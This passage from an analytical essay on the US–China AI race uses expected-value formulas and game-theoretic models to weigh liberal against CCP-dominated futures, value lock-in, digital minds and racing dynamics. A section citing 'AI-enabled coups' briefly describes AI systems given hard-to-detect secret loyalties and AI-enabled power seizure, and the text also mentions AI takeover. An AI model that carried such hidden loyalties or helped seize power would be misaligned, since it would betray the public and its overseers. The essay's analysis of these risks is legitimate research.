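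The winner might also choose not to lock in any particular values. Perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution to pursue a goal that they could never change. Some rulers might make only a procedure permanent, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, and let it alter everything else. But a dictator who could still change their mind would not necessarily let anyone else decide. The dictator might take a very long time to improve, or might get worse.

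Openness can also end later. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. That is a good reason to expect lock-in at some point, but not to expect the winner of the present race to cause it. Hanson worries that people may cause lock-in by accident. He thinks a central power set up to limit competition and protect reflection would probably fix values much faster than competition would. A liberal coalition that dominated the world to keep it free would run the same risk.

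### Counting values that fade

A simple model shows how long a rival's values have to last to justify a dangerous race. Let r be the chance per century that civilisation ends, whoever rules it. Let d be the chance per century that lock-in breaks while civilisation survives. Suppose a liberal victory is better than a rival's by the same amount D in every century that lock-in holds. If it never breaks, the expected difference is $D/r$, by the same sum as in the reply to Thorstad. If it can break, a later century counts only if civilisation and lock-in have both lasted until then. The expected difference becomes

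$$D\left[1+(1-r)(1-d)+(1-r)^2(1-d)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{D}{r+d-rd}$$

Dividing the second result by the first gives the share of its permanent weight that the difference in values keeps:

$$\frac{r}{r+d-rd}$$

With an r of 0.1% and a d of 1%, the share is 0.001/0.01099, or about 9%.

The table applies this to the running example, in which racing raises the liberal state's chance of leading from 0.5 to 0.8 and a rival's permanent rule would be worth 0.1. It assumes that once the rival's lock-in breaks, history continues as it would have after a liberal victory.

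| Chance per century that lock-in breaks (d) | Average length of the rule if civilisation survives | Share of permanent weight at r = 0.1% | Tolerable loss at r = 0.1% | Tolerable loss at r = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 200 years | 0.2% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 1% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 9% | 2.5% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 50% | 15% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 91% | 29% | 33% |
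| 0 | Permanent | 100% | 33% | 33% |

If a rival's rule would last about as long as past tyrannies have, even the first row overstates the case for racing. At an r of 0.1%, Russell would be right, and almost no added danger would be worth accepting. Even ten thousand years of tyranny, about twice the length of recorded history, would justify giving up only 2.5% of humanity's chance of survival, because at that r civilisation can expect to last a hundred thousand years after the lock-in ends. But rule lasting millions of years, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think feasible, would justify nearly as large a loss as permanent rule.

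Jaspers's pessimism makes more sense in the last column, because at a risk of 10% per century humanity may well go extinct before even a thousand-year tyranny ends. But if later centuries are very safe, lock-in has to be extremely durable to matter much. When r is 0.01% and d is 1%, the difference in values has only 1% of the weight it would have if it were permanent.

Someone who is unsure about d should calculate the share for each possible value and then average the shares, rather than put the average d into the formula. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival would lock in its values for good, and an 80% chance that they would fade at 1% per century. With an r of 0.1%, the average share is 20% × 100% plus 80% × 9%, or about 27%, which gives a tolerable loss of about 8%. Using the average d of 0.8% would give a share of only 11%. Nearly three-quarters of the 27% comes from the one-in-five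 chance of permanence. For anyone with beliefs like these, the case for racing depends much more on whether a truly permanent regime is possible and likely than on whether an impermanent one would last five thousand years or ten thousand.

The table also leaves out the possibility that liberal values could fade after a liberal victory. Suppose each side's lock-in has a 1% chance per century of breaking, r is 0.1%, and the future after a break is worth 0.5 whoever won. The tolerable loss then rises from 2.5% to about 5%, because the future the state puts at risk by racing is worth only about half as much, while its gain from winning is no larger than before.

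## How much better a liberal future would be

$V_L$ and $V_A$ measure the value of the future after a liberal victory and after a rival's, not the quality of today's governments. Most of that future lies in centuries when nobody now in office will be in charge and most minds may be digital.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use gambles to define such numbers in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay from MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). If a liberal victory is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a $V_A$ of 0.8 means that a certain victory for the rival is exactly as good as an 80% chance of a liberal victory and a 20% chance of extinction. Anyone who puts $V_A$ at 0.1 should think that an 85% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of a liberal victory is better than the certainty of the rival's rule. Some people who call that rule nearly worthless might hesitate over this gamble. Moorhouse and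 MacAskill allow that someone could also think the gamble better but refuse to impose it on others.

Happiness surveys don't help much in estimating how much better a liberal future would be than one dominated by the CCP. In the discussion under OscarD's *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), one commenter noted that the World Happiness Report ranks China 68th of 147 countries, below Taiwan and South Korea but above Mongolia and Indonesia. Another pointed to a 2023 Ipsos survey that put China first, though Ipsos asked people online and so missed much of the poorer half of the country. Even a perfect survey would describe life at China's present income and under a government that still fears losing power, and AI could change both.

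### Good lives under the Party

Oscar Delaney, who works on international AI governance and posts on the forum as OscarD, wanted to check that his support for an American victory was not merely selfish. Counting mainly people's welfare, he tentatively expects the average person to live fairly well in a future run by the Chinese Communist Party. The Party polices speech because it fears being overthrown. If superintelligent AI made that impossible, and everybody knew it, the Party might tolerate protest and use tiny drones to stop only people who turned violent. AI might also run a planned economy well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward.

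OscarD expects the persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs to make up very little of the total, because the Party will have assimilated its minorities, perhaps brutally, or left them out when it settles space. Nearly all the trillions of people in that future would be culturally Han Chinese. This reasoning holds if only welfare counts, but it also means that the forecast improves if a people disappears. He grants that anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake should rate this future considerably lower.

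He has doubts about the rest as well. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure, and free speech that can't change anything may not add much to a life. In the comments he also worried that once AI does all the useful work, a government that needs neither workers nor votes has less reason to look after its people. He thought the Party would probably still share the benefits, but he would be more surprised if the United States left its citizens badly deprived than if the Party did.

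Others expect the opposite. One commenter thought a party that is at least nominally communist might share wealth more equally than a country where the heads of AI companies owned everything. *China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 essay, judges how a country would distribute future abundance by how it distributes what it has now. It argues that America's record points to a permanent oligarchy, and concludes that a Chinese victory wouldn't be much worse. That seems a fair reason to lower $V_L$, though a country's inequality today is weak evidence of how poor its poorest people would be if everything were cheap.

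OscarD still wants the United States to lead, because he thinks a comfortable future under the Party would miss most of the value humanity could achieve. The best futures may depend on moral ideas nobody has had yet. In recent centuries people have come to give more moral weight to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and his impression is that most of this change began in the West. He doubts that "Xi Jinping Thought" is the final stage of moral progress, and expects a plural society to keep finding new moral ideas.

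The historical evidence for this is thin. When a commenter asked what supported the claim that Western moral philosophy is stronger, OscarD admitted it was more "vibes-based" than based on anything he could cite. Another commenter brought up Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences and stressed human equality long before the utilitarians did. Taiwan is better evidence. It shares much of China's cultural heritage, and OscarD rates it far above the mainland on liberalism, pluralism and moral innovation, so he blames the system of government rather than Chinese culture. If he is right, $V_A$ depends a good deal on whether that system would last after the victory.

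He is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by his own values, and quite uncertain how much better.

### Reasons to expect a small difference

The essayist Scott Alexander thinks the difference is too small to matter. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he imagines that AI has packed several thousand years of progress into a few years and still obeys its owner. Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, but nobody could revolt against the owner of such a system. Wealth would be so plentiful that a ruler could share it and give up almost nothing. Any ruler who isn't a sadist could let people enjoy it, and Alexander thinks that includes Xi, Joe Biden (then the US president) and Mark Zuckerberg. He would not accept a lower chance of survival to replace one of them with another.

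This is fairly persuasive about how comfortable people would be. It is weaker on the political questions that Alexander would happily leave to the National People's Congress, the American Constitution or Meta's corporate charter. One of these is how freely people may have children. He thinks they surely shouldn't be banned from having any, but surely shouldn't be so free that trillions of children spread across the galaxy at close to the speed of light. That decision could determine nearly all of the future's value if value is the sum of everyone's welfare, though Alexander is right that it hardly matters if value has a low ceiling.

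Even on the first view, the question makes $V_L$ and $V_A$ differ only if the two governments would answer it differently, and neither has a policy on it.

The two sides' distant descendants might also differ less than their founders. Another of OscarD's commenters found his analysis "oddly static", since the worldview of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in the last hundred years, and AI might give Chinese people more free time to discuss moral philosophy. OscarD replied that superintelligence could also lock in the leaders' values. The earlier table of fading values showed that the likelihood of lock-in matters a great deal. But people who don't expect lock-in can't rely on the Party's present ideology to argue for a low $V_A$.

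### One mistake that lasts

"No Easy Eutopia" gives a different reason to doubt that a liberal victory would be worth much. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They argue that a single moral error could leave even a rich, free and contented civilisation far short of this, and that its people might never notice.

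Their most worrying example is the treatment of digital minds, which could vastly outnumber biological people. If the law treats them as it treats software today, their owners can do what they like with them. The digital minds might suffer, or just have much worse lives than they could have had. It might also be wrong to own them at all, even if they enjoyed their work. But giving them full rights could be a mistake too. Digital minds can multiply quickly, so they would soon hold most of the votes, and anyone who thinks human values are specially important might see the result as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile. A liberal government can't avoid the problem by staying neutral, because leaving the law as it is would also be a choice.

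Theories of what makes a life go well raise a similar problem. Today it makes little practical difference whether wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, getting what you want, or things like knowledge and friendship, since money and health usually help with all of them. But an advanced civilisation could design minds that felt constant bliss but knew nothing and had no friends. If it chose the wrong theory, it could fill the universe with lives that lack what makes a life go well.

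Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of factors. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. A future in the top thousandth scores about 0.48. A very low score on one factor makes the product low even if the others are high, much as severe chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well.

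Their model doesn't compare countries, but it can easily be extended to do so. Suppose a rival's victory leads to an average of 0.5 on each factor and a liberal victory to an average of 0.6. The rival's future is then worth 0.031, which is 40% of the liberal future's 0.078, so the tolerable loss in the running example is 20%. If the liberal side had this advantage on only one factor, the rival's future would be worth 83% as much as the liberal one, and the tolerable loss would be 5%. Small advantages can therefore make a strong case for racing, as long as they are spread across many factors.

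The same arithmetic can also favour the rival. A liberal civilisation that averaged 0.6 on four factors but 0.2 on digital minds would be worth 0.026, less than its rival. If both sides would treat digital minds equally badly, the error would cancel out of the comparison, as the size of the future did. Fixing it could still be worth more than winning, because raising the liberal civilisation's score on digital minds from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple the value of its future.

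Assuming the factors are independent makes the outlook too gloomy. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other questions right too. If one underlying quality set all five factors to the same score, the average product would be a sixth, over five times what it is when they are independent. The best argument for a liberal society may be that it has such a quality, the ability to notice and correct its mistakes.

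### Keeping the means to change

In 1800 the United States had elections and a free press, but it also had slavery. If it could have made its values permanent then, it would have kept slavery too. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are living through a moral catastrophe now. They say the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals every year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. So today's liberal values are probably not good enough to keep forever either. Aschenbrenner defends democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and that is also a reason to keep today's values open to change.

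Invented numbers show how much of the case for racing could rest on a liberal winner staying open to correction. Suppose today's liberal values would produce a future worth 0.1 of the best feasible one if nobody ever changed them, and the Party's would produce 0.08. With both locked in, the tolerable loss is only 6%. Now suppose a liberal winner stays open to correction and has a 30% chance of reaching the best feasible future. Its victory is then worth 0.37, and the tolerable loss rises to 28%. If the Party also has a 10% chance of reaching that future, the tolerable loss is 18%. A liberal state that raced in order to lock in its present values would therefore lose most of its reason for racing.

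People disagree about how well liberal societies correct themselves. In the comments on the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist described the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million Indonesians. Western governments encouraged the killings and supplied intelligence while presenting liberal democracy as a path to freedom for everyone. One of the essay's writers agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but replied that the CIA had to hide its Cold War operations from Congress and the public because they broke the system's own principles, and that a free press, courts and elections then let Americans find out what had happened and condemn it. Another commenter, a liberal, warned that communists have also condemned Stalin in communist terms, and that liberals shouldn't treat every liberal crime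 as a departure from liberalism.

The reply about the press and the courts is good, but the declassified files came too late to help the dead. If an AI-powered state made such a mistake permanent, discovering it afterwards would be no use. Correction has also worked best for victims who could vote, testify or march, or who had relatives who could. Farmed animals can't do any of these things, and liberal democracies still farm them. One of OscarD's commenters suggested that China might switch to meat substitutes sooner, because it is pragmatic about technology and Americans might politicize the subject. Digital minds owned by a company would be in the animals' position unless the law gave them a voice.

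MacAskill wants to reach "viatopia", his term for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, without choosing now what that future should be. He thinks viatopia would probably have very little existential risk, many moral points of view, and careful deliberation before any major decision. A liberal victory would be most valuable if it led to viatopia.

But keeping the future open may require some permanent rules, such as a ban on seizing power or a guarantee of elections. Such rules contain moral judgements, which could be wrong. It is also difficult to decide who should take part in the deliberation. Giving every living person an equal say seems fair, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that fanatics would use their say to end the discussion. Nor is everyone else committed to following the evidence. The essay cites research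 in which about a fifth of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on it. Excluding people for their opinions would be illiberal, and it would give a great deal of power to whoever decided whom to exclude.

### Futures worse than extinction

$V_A$ or $V_L$ would be negative only if suffering outweighed everything good in the future. Human rulers could cause this on purpose or through indifference, just as an indifferent AI might cause it by building worker minds that felt pain.

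OscarD argued that the moral views he shares, such as utilitarianism and concern for all beings that can feel, are more common in the West. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy, replied that the views he would most oppose are also more common there, in particular the belief that some behaviour and even some thoughts deserve eternal divine punishment. Dai also feared that Western subcultures would break away into space colonies with vast computing power and their own rules. Dai was torn and found both futures "incredibly risky", but thought a future dominated by the Party might be slightly better, despite Dai's family history with it.

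In February 2026 David Althaus answered with results from a survey he and Clare Harris had run. Roughly 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans, although most Chinese people are atheist or agnostic. If that is right, Dai's worry counts against a Chinese victory.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the full results of the survey, which covered 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed its quality checks. The researchers asked, for instance, whether, if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. To count as a consistent supporter, a person had to agree, choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Consistent supporters made up 11–14%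 of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Two similar questions gave somewhat lower figures overall. Althaus's ranges are consistent with the report if they cover all three questions.

Dai didn't trust the data because one table in the supplementary files implied that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. Althaus explained that the table included people who had failed the checks, and that the 58% figure fell to 10% once they were excluded. Dai answered that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the ones who passed were probably less careful than the Americans too. Harris replied that someone answering at random would be very unlikely to count as a consistent supporter, and that the headline shares hardly changed when she put the excluded people back in.

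Harris seems right about random answers. Agreeing meant choosing one of the top three points on a seven-point scale, and "Forever" was one of eleven options, so someone choosing at random would count as a supporter of hell only about 4% of the time. But careless people don't always choose at random, and someone who kept picking the last option could pass all three tests.

The comparison between countries has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited people in China through one website and at least some of the Americans through another. Of the Americans from the second website, 39% were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of the Americans from the first. The lower figure is closer to the true share, so the survey may have missed many of the religious Americans Dai was worried about. The finding that a noticeable minority in every country endorsed eternal torture is harder to dismiss,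 though some of them may have read the question quickly and only meant that they disliked evil people.

Very few of them would try to build a hell. According to the report, no serious theologian is known to have recommended it, and Christianity and Islam both leave such judgement to God. But the report warns that a powerful AI could make acting on a preference as easy as answering a survey.

Even a small chance of this would matter. MacAskill tentatively thinks that bad things such as suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. Using the upper figure, suppose a future devoted to punishment is worth −10. The table starts with $V_L = 1$ and $V_A = 0.8$ and adds to each an invented chance of such a future.

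| Chance after a liberal victory | Chance after a rival's victory | $V_L$ | $V_A$ | Tolerable loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 6% |
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 0.26 | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.26 | 14% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 | None, because the rival's victory is better |
| 10% | 10% | −0.1 | −0.28 | The rule no longer applies |

If only the liberal side carried the danger, a chance of just under 2% would be enough to make the rival's victory better. No public survey could show which side's chance is two percentage points higher. If both sides carry the same 5% chance, the tolerable loss rises from 6% to 14%, because the future that racing puts at risk is worth less than half as much.

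Pluralism could be a weakness of a liberal future. One of OscarD's commenters expected a future led by the United States to have a wider range of outcomes, including worse worst cases. A liberal civilisation that let every group run its own star systems might let one of them create a hell. Other groups might not intervene, because the hell was too well defended or because they thought it wrong to interfere with another culture. At MacAskill's weights, a civilisation would have to devote between 9% and 20% of its resources to suffering before that suffering cancelled out the good done with the rest. But on a view where the value of good things has a low cap and bad things count separately, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that a civilisation spread over $10^{22}$ stars would fail to be mostly great if it used even one star's worth of resources for bad ends.

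A ban on deliberate torture would improve the future whoever won the AI race. The United States and China would also have less reason to fight over such a ban than over elections or a free press.

### Who would hold the power

If a state won the AI race, its citizens' values would not necessarily prevail. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a writer who is neither American nor Chinese asks what it would even mean to align an AGI with "Democracy" or the American Constitution. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* thought that in practice an AGI would obey whoever was in office when it arrived. Presidents and Party leaders both get to the top by seeking power, and the commenter thought it naive to expect either to give up a chance to keep it.

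Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* notes that dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants. Loyal machines could free them from that dependence, and could do the same for an elected president. The paper also warns that someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or that a few people could keep for themselves the systems best at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Forethought expects the most likely plotters to be heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and thinks they could succeed even in an established democracy.

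It might seem that a high risk of a coup at home would destroy the case for beating a foreign autocrat. It does so only if racing makes the coup more likely. Let c be the chance that someone seizes power after a liberal victory, and suppose that person's rule would be worth 0.1, the same as the rival's. Then

$$V_L = (1-c) + 0.1c$$

If c is zero, the tolerable loss in the running example is 33%. If c is 30% with or without a race, the tolerable loss is still 31%, because the coup risk lowers the value of surviving almost as much as it lowers the value of winning. But if c is 10% under restraint and 30% with racing, because hurrying puts the technology in fewer hands, the tolerable loss falls to 16%. If racing raised c to about 44%, winning more often would bring no benefit.

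The person who took over might also be worse than the rival. A Party leader can inherit a dictatorship, but someone who seizes power in a democracy must be willing to overthrow it. If that person's rule were worth −0.5, an increase in c from 10% to 30% would wipe out the gain from racing.

Once a few people hold power, their character may matter more than the difference between the two countries. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher commenting on OscarD's essay, asked how each country's leaders would decide what to do and whether they would use new technology to become wiser. A cautious autocrat who took good advice might do better than an elected president who ignored advice and stayed in office by force.

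Protecting a democracy from its own leaders doesn't require a race. In the same example, cutting c from 30% to 10% under restraint would raise the expected value of the future by 22% without lowering the chance of survival.

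## How competition changes the chance of catastrophe

The break-even rule treats the danger of racing as fixed and known before a state decides. In a real race, the danger depends on what both sides do, which depends on how badly each wants to stop the other from winning. A government that puts $V_A$ at 0.1 will probably cut more corners on safety than one that puts it at 0.8, and its rival may place a similarly low value on a liberal victory. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show how these beliefs affect the chance of survival.

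### Trading safety for speed

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's level of safety affects the outcome, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

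A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity:

$$e = \frac{\text{own win} - \text{rival's win}}{\text{own win} - \text{disaster}}$$

On the impartial scale, with extinction at zero, enmity is $1 - V_A/V_L$. A liberal state therefore has an enmity of 0.2 if it puts $V_A$ at 0.8, and 0.9 if it puts $V_A$ at 0.1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The model doesn't allow enmity above 1, so it leaves out anyone who thinks $V_A$ is negative.

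Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If all n teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and letting another team win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is that its AI will be riskier by ε if it wins, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

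$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.9, each team chooses a safety level of 0.56, and the chance of disaster is 44%. If enmity is 0.2, both choose complete safety. But when μ is lower, skill matters less and cutting corners matters more, so even mild rivals can be dangerous. With a μ of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 25% at an enmity of 0.2 and 83% at 0.9.

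### Conviction and danger

The belief that the winner's values matter greatly therefore makes the race more dangerous. In the running example, lowering $V_A$ from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the tolerable loss from 6% to 33%. If both sides think this way about each other, the risk they actually run rises too.

Teams that cut safety may gain nothing from it. In the two-team example with an enmity of 0.9, each team still wins half the time, because both cut safety equally. With complete safety on both sides, each could have expected a payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. By racing, each gets 0.56 times that, or about 0.31. Yet each team has done the best it could given what the other was doing.

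If both governments were impartial and agreed about $V_L$ and $V_A$, one would want the other to win, and there would be no race of this kind. The model applies only if each side thinks its own victory is better. On a single impartial scale they can't both be right, so at least one is risking everyone's survival because of an error. This doesn't show that the liberal state is the one in error, but a state that puts $V_A$ at 0.1 should not assume that the race will be as safe as one between mild rivals.

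Optimism about AI successors makes this worse. If takeover is worth $V_M$ instead of zero, enmity becomes $(V_L - V_A)/(V_L - V_M)$. With $V_L = 1$ and $V_A = 0.8$, raising $V_M$ from 0 to 0.5 doubles enmity from 0.2 to 0.4, because takeover is less bad while defeat is as bad as before.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

In this model, the world is safest when teams know nothing about where anyone stands in the race, though one might expect that knowledge to make them more careful. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with a μ of 1.

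| What each team knows | Disaster at enmity 0.2 | Disaster at enmity 0.5 | Disaster at enmity 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Only its own capability | 44% | 56% | 65% |
| Everyone's capability | 19% | 42% | 63% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety, since it has little hope of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. It would rather lose and get a payoff of s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams, as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. Complete safety therefore requires a lead of 0.2 when enmity is 0.2, and a lead of 0.9 when enmity is 0.9. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan of using a wide lead to improve safety, but the more each side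 dreads the other's victory, the wider the lead has to be.

Adding teams usually raises the danger. When nobody's capability is known and enmity is 0.9, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 44% to 78%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

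Toby Ord doubts that competitors would settle for very low safety. According to the abstract of his unpublished model, companies in AI races have better options, such as choosing at random who drops out. A coin toss would give each team in the example 0.55 instead of 0.31. But the loser would have to watch the other side build the AI, which two companies might accept more easily than two governments.

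### When each side would stop if the other did

People who favour racing usually see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view, each side would most like to race alone, followed by neither side racing, then both racing, and lastly holding back while the other races. Each side therefore races whatever the other does, although both would rather that neither raced than that both did.

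Whether this describes AI depends on the numbers. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the first country to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay an expected cost c if either of them accelerates. A country that goes slowly against an accelerating rival gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a slow rival therefore gains

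$$(0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

and costs c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which going slowly together is stable, but so is racing together.

Setting x to 0.2, A to 1 and B to $V_A$ reproduces the running example. The gain is 0.06 if $V_A$ is 0.8 and 0.27 if it is 0.1, the same increases in K that racing produced there. Two countries that expect only a modest difference between their victories can therefore escape the dilemma if the expected loss from acceleration exceeds 6% of the value of winning. If they expect a huge difference, the loss must exceed 27%.

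*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. It also argues that how bad losing would be doesn't matter, because a side that breaks the pause has no active rival to lose to. But this assumes that the pause has a fixed value, regardless of who might win later.

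A pause may only postpone the contest. If each side is equally likely to win afterwards, the pause is worth $(1 + V_A)/2$, while building alone with a chance of doom $q$ is worth $1 - q$. The pause is then stable only if $q$ is at least half of enmity ($1 - V_A$), which is 10% when $V_A$ is 0.8 and 45% when $V_A$ is 0.1. The value of losing matters again here because a side that pauses may still lose later.

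### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* analyzes when two states that may be unequally matched would pause. To each state, its own safe win is worth 1, its rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. Enmity is how much worse a rival's safe win is than one's own, divided by how much worse a catastrophe is, which gives W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4), enmity is 0.2.

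In this model, a state that pauses takes full precautions but can still win later. A state that races goes faster and, if it wins, has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the paper's main case, if two states are equally matched and one pauses, racing raises the other's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The paper sorts the results into four worlds. The last column gives the level of enmity at which two equally matched states would be in each world, calculated from the paper's formulas.

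| World | What the states do | Enmity between equals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Below 0.10 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race | 0.10 to 0.39 |
| Preemption | Both race, whatever the other does | Above 0.39 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Needs a clear leader |

Two states that each value the other's victory at 0.8 are in the world called Trust, where a pause is stable if each believes the other will keep to it. If they value it at 0.1, they are in Preemption, and the boundary between the two worlds is at about 0.61. Uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed makes pausing easier. If the paper's measure of uncertainty doubles, racing alone raises the chance of winning only to 68%, and the states at 0.8 move into Safe Harmony, though those at 0.1 still race.

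Subversion matters because the United States is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides paused, and each side has an enmity of 0.4. The laggard will race, since that raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The leader still prefers to pause, even though its own chance falls to 67%. Its caution keeps the chance of catastrophe at 5%, compared with 15% if both raced, but its rival gets part of the benefit.

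The weakest number in the model is the 15%, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. Of more than 2,700 researchers surveyed, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, while median forecasts of extinction were around 5%. The researchers were estimating the total risk from AI, but the model uses 15% as the risk that racing adds and assumes that pausing removes all of it. If pausing left a risk of 10% and racing kept the same advantage in speed, equally matched states would keep a mutual pause only if enmity was below 0.14, so states that valued the other's victory at 0.8 would race.

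The paper finds that the conditions for a pause are limited today but argues that they are improving, because polls, open letters and government summits show growing concern about AI. This is encouraging, but worry about extinction doesn't show how bad voters think it would be compared with losing to China, and that comparison determines what states do in the model.

### When shared ruin deters nobody

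Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The economist David Tan argues that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI, because it hurts them equally whoever goes first. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of ruin to each side, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the prize that goes to the side that comes second. The leader and the follower then expect

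$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Each side deploys once L exceeds F. The D term is the same in both lines and cancels, so deployment begins when V exceeds $I/((1-2S)\pi)$.

As an invented example, let π be 0.8, V be 3, D be 20, I be 1 and S be 0. Deploying is then worth −2.6, and letting the rival deploy is worth −4. If D rises to 100, these values fall to −18.6 and −20. Deploying is better by 1.4 in both cases, even though both sides would be better off if neither deployed. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players deploy despite an expected loss, and this range widens as D grows.

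The arithmetic is right, but each side can choose only between deploying a dangerous system and watching its rival deploy an equally dangerous one. They cannot both wait. Tan says the race is already under way and that the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Abraham and colleagues would agree about that situation. In their model, a country that is certain its rival will accelerate should accelerate too, because it will incur c either way. They disagree with Tan about whether one side's restraint can change what the other does, or how safely it does it.

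Tan also assumes that S is close to zero, so that coming second is worth almost nothing even if the winner's AI is safe. At an S of 0.5 there is no advantage in going first, and the suicide region disappears. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the winnings. But S divides a single prize, so the follower's gain is the leader's loss. On the impartial scale, a rival's victory can be worth 0.8 without making a liberal victory worth any less. Leaving the leader the whole prize and giving the follower's side a value of $(1-e)\pi V$ changes the deployment threshold to

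$$V = \frac{I}{e\pi}$$

At an enmity of 0.2, AGI has to be five times as valuable before anyone deploys it as it would at an enmity of 1, but at 0.9 it has to be only 11% more valuable. D still cancels out, so respect for the rival's values delays deployment, but the prospect of catastrophe doesn't deter it.

The risk of catastrophe can deter a state from racing if holding back makes the rival's AI safer. Suppose that hurrying to be first leaves a 70% chance of survival, while letting the rival go first, with nobody close behind it, leaves 90%. If the cost of deployment is negligible, hurrying is worth 0.70 and holding back is worth 0.9 × $V_A$. A state that puts $V_A$ at 0.8 should hold back, since 0.72 is slightly more than 0.70, but it should hurry if it puts $V_A$ at 0.1. If the rival would be just as reckless without competition, holding back is worth only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 even when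 $V_A$ is 0.8, and Tan's conclusion holds again. However, Tan's model assumes that safety improves with research time, so a rival that felt free to wait could deploy a safer AI.

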